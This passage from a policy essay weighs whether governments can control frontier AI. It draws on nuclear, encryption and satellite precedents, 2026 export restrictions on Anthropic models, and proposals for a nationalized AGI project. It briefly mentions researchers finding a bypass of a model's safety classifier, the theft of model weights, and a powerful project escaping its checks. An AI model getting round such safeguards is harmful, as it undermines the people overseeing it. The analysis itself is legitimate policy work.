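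| Satellite imagery | Private companies | Governments, businesses and news organizations | Satellites and rockets | France and Russia, later China | Operating licences; one exclusive contract; requests | About 15 years for the sharpest American pictures |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Businesses and the public worldwide | Advanced chips | Rivals with somewhat weaker models | Export licences | 18 days |
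| Federal review of frontier models | AI companies | Businesses and the public worldwide | Advanced chips | Foreign developers outside the review | None, because companies volunteer | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get a model |
| Stolen or open weights | The original developer | Nobody needs to buy them | Chips to run the model | Anyone with a copy | Export licences for chips | Ends once a copy is out |

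### Funding and the conditions that come with it

Government funding did not reliably predict whether control held. Governments paid for the atomic bomb and for the first work on public-key encryption, yet outsiders had both within a few years. Silex Systems developed its enrichment process commercially, but the US government classified parts of it without opposition.

Private funding matters mainly because a company needs customers to earn its money back, and in a large market it loses a lot of revenue by keeping its technology secret. Software companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, while bomb components had no comparable market.

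Governments can control a technology more easily when customers can use the product without receiving the sensitive part. Power companies, for example, can use enriched uranium without having the technology to enrich it. Encryption was harder to control because customers needed the sensitive part, the strong cipher itself. AI is somewhere in between. Customers can use a model without receiving its weights, but if the danger is that someone will use the model to break into computers, access to it is all they need.

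Independent discovery has ended government control of technologies both with and without a commercial market. Laser fusion had no commercial customers, yet foreign scientists published results that American scientists had to keep secret. The Americans obeyed their secrecy rules, but the rules protected less and less. This happened because scientists in several countries had read the same earlier papers and were working on the same problems, not because of private funding.

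Control fails faster and is harder to restore when a technology is easy to copy. American companies sold both encryption and satellite pictures to foreign customers, and foreign suppliers offered both, but the limits on satellite pictures lasted about three times as long as the limits on browser encryption. One likely reason is that a new competitor had to build and launch a satellite, while two Australian programmers could give strong web encryption away. The comparison is rough because officials relaxed the satellite limits in stages.

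In nearly every case where control failed, the technology was available from other suppliers, while the most durable success involved a scarce material. There are too few cases to measure how much each condition matters, and in AI the conditions that make control difficult occur together. Frontier models have a world market, foreign developers are close behind, and a thief can copy a model's weights in hours.

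If the Defense Department had paid Anthropic to develop Fable 5, officials could have classified the model under the ordinary rules and chosen its users from the start, without stretching export law to withdraw it. But this greater legal power would not have stopped Moonshot AI from publishing Kimi K3 a few weeks later.

### The competence–control trade-off

Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that a government that depends on private experts cannot have both the most capable experts and the tightest control. Companies are useful because they have independent expertise and use it efficiently, and strict oversight interferes with both. But if officials leave a company alone, it may put too little effort into what the military needs, or develop or sell technology in ways the government does not want.

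Johansen and Kruck describe four modes of control that governments can use to handle the problem. They expect a government's choice to depend on how fast the technology is changing and how strong the government's geopolitical competition is.

| Mode of control | What the government does | When they expect it | When they find it in US policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its own research with that of companies | Both pressures are moderate | 1990s |
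| Soft regulation | Encourages voluntary guidelines and enforces little | Technology is changing fast; competition is moderate | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Centralized capacity-building | Develops its own expertise so that it can do without companies | Technology is changing slowly; competition is strong | Mid to late 2010s |
| Hard regulation | Relies on companies but binds them with strict rules, monitoring and penalties | Both pressures are strong | Early 2020s |

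When breakthroughs come quickly, officials fall behind and need outside experts, so they are reluctant to get in the way. When a rival country's military strength approaches their own country's, officials trust companies less, because the companies may want to do business with the rival. On this theory, regulation is hard when both happen at once, because officials then need the companies more but trust them less.

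The evidence comes from US policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. In the 1990s the United States spent about 13 times as much on defence as China, and AI was just starting to recover from a long slump. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed the technology with universities and companies. In the following decade the average yearly number of AI patents almost tripled. Officials still saw China mainly as an economic competitor and set few rules for AI companies. The Army treated Boeing as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked vehicles with and without crews, but had trouble overseeing the company and eventually cancelled the programme.

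By 2015 US defence spending was only 3.7 times China's, and growth in AI patents had stalled. The Pentagon put more money into its own research agencies and in 2018 opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It struggled to hire experts, and a Navy programme for a combat drone produced a refuelling aircraft instead. AI patents rose by 62.7 percent between 2021 and 2022, but China was still a strong rival. The government spent more on private AI but also imposed more rules. It banned exports of AI chips to China, kept a list of drones that met its security standards, and stopped agencies from buying Chinese drones.

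Johansen and Kruck make a good case that party politics does not explain these changes. Soft regulation began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama. Centralized capacity-building began in Obama's second term and peaked under Trump, although one might have expected a Republican president to leave more to business.

Their measurement of technological change is less convincing. They call it moderate in the mid to late 2010s, partly because patenting had levelled off. But *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, includes a timeline in which AI beats people at classifying images in 2015 and a world Go champion in 2016. If those count as breakthroughs, both pressures were already strong, and by their argument hard regulation should have come several years earlier. Their sample is also small, at four periods in one country, and because a government usually uses several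 modes at once, deciding which one prevailed is partly a matter of judgement.

### Did the theory predict 2026?

Both pressures looked strong in 2026. AI models had improved quickly at finding software flaws, and Lutnick cited Chinese and Russian military intelligence when he restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Johansen and Kruck's theory therefore predicts hard regulation, with binding rules that officials enforce on companies.

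The June export order threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, and the Defense Department tried to exclude the company from military supply chains. But both measures targeted one company, and the export order ended after 18 days without becoming a general rule. The main policies that applied to several companies were voluntary. Executive Order 14409 explicitly ruled out using its review to create mandatory licensing, and the White House accord of September relied on companies to choose their own auditors.

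The new federal bodies did little to change this. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that in October Trump put Clayton in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). A month later the Justice Department announced a task force on AI crime. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its work as coordinating investigations, setting enforcement priorities and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". These bodies may make enforcement more consistent, but neither announcement created new duties for AI developers.

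American policy in 2026 was therefore mostly soft regulation, with occasional coercion. A defender of the theory could reply that competition with China was easing, since Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that AI needed safety measures. Under the theory, moderate competition and fast technological change would lead to soft regulation, which is what happened. But if competition in the same year can be classed as either strong or moderate, the theory fits almost any outcome. Researchers would need to fix a measure of competition in advance.

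The president's views explain what happened in 2026 better than they explain the earlier periods. His administration had dropped the Biden rule on exporting model weights, and Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that too much restriction would paralyse a promising technology. Johansen and Kruck wrote about military AI, whereas the 2026 measures mostly concerned commercial models. Their theory may work better for weapons, which have fewer civilian customers to object to strict rules.

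The cases show the trade-off more clearly than they show the predicted pattern. Anthropic's new classifier made Fable 5 safer but slightly less useful, and the Pentagon tried to exclude a supplier whose help it probably still needed.

Competition between suppliers can ease the trade-off, as it did when the Pentagon turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. The wartime bomb project also combined excellent scientists with tight secrecy, but the conditions were unusual because the scientists feared a German bomb and no other American employer could offer them the same work. Even so, Tolman's committee warned that decades of close control would weaken the country.

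### Contractors, chips and trade secrets

Private companies helped build the Cold War arsenal and kept many of its secrets. Adam Tooze's newspaper column *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"* cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, and much of that money went to private contractors. If such companies could work in secret for half a century, private ownership does not by itself make control difficult.

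This is a strong objection, and AT&T's history supports it. The group that spread the transistor also ran the secret laboratory at Sandia. But at Sandia it worked under a government contract on weapons with no civilian market, while it had developed the transistor for its own business. The obstacle is therefore better described as a company choosing its own research and selling the results widely. Most frontier AI developers do that, unlike most Cold War weapons contractors.

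A different objection is that AI resembles nuclear technology more than software, because it needs a great deal of hardware. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) thought that only a handful of companies could do the most advanced work, and that the cost of computing and energy might keep the number small. Egan and colleagues put the US share of the world's AI computing power at 74.4 percent. A government that can find the companies and their data centres ought to be able to control them, as the Atomic Energy Commission controlled a fairly small number of licensed sites.

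Officials used this advantage in June, when one telephone call and one letter were enough to take Fable 5 offline. But companies use the same chips for harmless and dangerous models, so a government cannot lock them all away as it did plutonium. Scarce hardware also limits training more than copying, because people who download published weights need far fewer chips than the developer needed to train the model. And Chinese companies found enough computing power to train GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The satellite business also depends on expensive hardware, and American control weakened as more countries learned to build it.

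Companies also have their own reasons to keep secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their best models, and OpenAI withheld the training method for o1 because a competitor could use it. If companies already protect what the government wants kept secret, their independence may be less of a problem than it seems.

A company's interest in secrecy helps the government, but it is much weaker than the government's own. A company has less reason to defend against a foreign state than against a competitor. It also has to let customers use its model, and the model's answers can help a rival train another one. Enriched uranium reveals far less about the machines that produced it. Trade secrecy may keep a method from other companies for a few months, as it did with o1, but it offers little protection against a state.

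### A government-led AI project

If AI is hard to control because the government does not run it, the government could take it over. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) and argues that it is too dangerous to leave to a few very rich owners. The R Street Institute takes the opposite view in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where Adam Thierer writes that every major technological revolution produces calls for central control.

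The companies have not asked for nationalization, although their leaders have called for more government involvement. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, thinks AI companies want this because the state would take on their legal liabilities, such as those for copyright infringement. Karp sells software to the government, so he is not a neutral judge, but nationalization could leave taxpayers with the companies' debts and lawsuits as well as their models.

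A president might be able to control the companies without buying them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a possible route through the Defense Production Act, in which the government would compel companies to accept contracts and claim priority on advanced chips, leaving too few for anyone else to train a frontier model. Zelikow and colleagues also think the act gives the president broad power over chips and could be used to make companies take part in defence work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether such measures would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. A court that wanted clear authority for a major economic decision might well reject a monopoly based on this 1950 supply law.

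#### What it would gain

A government AI project would restore much of the legal position the government had in the 1940s. Researchers would produce their results for the government, so officials could classify them without a new secrecy law. Staff would need clearances, and the project could keep its model weights in secure buildings. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* contrasts the close custody of US nuclear weapons with an AI business that depends on rapid, widespread use. A government project could keep its models in similarly close custody if it did not have to sell them.

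It is less clear whether a single project would be harder to steal from. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that thieves would have fewer security systems to attack, and that the project could afford better ones. But the project would be a more valuable target, and if it were very large, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several companies do now. The government could also provide strong security to several private developers or require it of them.

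A government AI project would not restore every Cold War condition. Millions of people use AI at work, whereas nobody outside government used hydrogen bombs. Officials would have to withhold the best models from businesses or sell them, and selling them would bring back many of the risks that secrecy was supposed to remove. Foreign developers would also keep working. If open models stayed four to seven months behind the best models, a secret American method would still lose much of its value within a year.

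#### Talent, money and speed

Zelikow and colleagues saw no prospect that public institutions could match the companies' capital, staff and experience. Egan and colleagues wrote that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone might invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. That is well above the federal government's annual spending on all research and development. Private companies own almost 94 percent of the AI computing power in the United States. The government would have to take this equipment from its owners, pay for it or build more.

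Money would not necessarily attract the researchers to a secret American project. Many are foreign citizens who could not easily get clearances, and companies already outbid one another for the best researchers. Zelikow and colleagues argue that enough of the staff must believe their work makes several countries safer. An engineer from Canada or India might not believe that about a secret American project, and some American engineers might not either.

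Forethought is unsure whether a single American project would be faster. Pooling every company's chips could speed up training, but one large organization would probably be more bureaucratic and would lose the variety of ideas that comes from several teams trying different approaches. China might respond with its own central project, leaving the American lead no larger. A single project would reduce racing between American companies, but teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could also slow a race.

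#### Scrutiny and the concentration of power

Competing companies examine one another's models and have the expertise to notice problems. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5 within days of its release. In a single secret project, the people best able to find a mistake would mostly work for the organization that had made it.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start such a project, but proposes safeguards in case it does. Technical experts would sit on a board with legal authority from Congress to approve or block new training runs. An audit team and a separate group of risk assessors would examine the work. Researchers who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case without revealing their names, and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause.

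These protections are sensible, and some would improve private companies too, but they depend on the government continuing to respect them. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became extremely powerful. An internal auditor is easier to remove than a competitor, and a president who wanted a favourable answer could pressure a board.

War on the Rocks argues that the case for private control has its own weakness, because Altman and Amodei make decisions that could affect millions of people but no voter elected them. A president is elected and faces at least some constraints, including impeachment. Yet a government that took over frontier AI would hold it alongside the army, the intelligence agencies and the police. Separate companies can resist an unlawful instruction, refuse to help or tell the public, as Anthropic did when it disagreed with the Pentagon.

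Forethought's best guess is that a single AGI project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it calls the question very uncertain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, however, argues that if the first AGI project might grow into a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democratic countries to run it under a temporary agreement than for one company or country to do so. The coalition could include foreign researchers whom an American project might exclude. It would also have to agree on who could see its secrets, a problem that divided the United States and Britain after their wartime work on the atomic bomb.

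Governments could also take a smaller role. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim, a business professor, suggests the Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent. This public body took over dams and power plants after Congress refused to sell them to Henry Ford. Kim also describes proposals for more public control of computing power, electricity and data, and for "golden shares", which would let a government veto company decisions that threatened public safety.

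A golden share would have given officials a clearer way to stop Fable 5 than an export rule about foreigners, without affecting Anthropic's staff or other products. Its terms would still have to specify what counts as a threat, who decides and how a company can appeal. The veto it carries would apply only to companies in which the government held such a share, and it would not stop a researcher from taking a training method to a competitor abroad.
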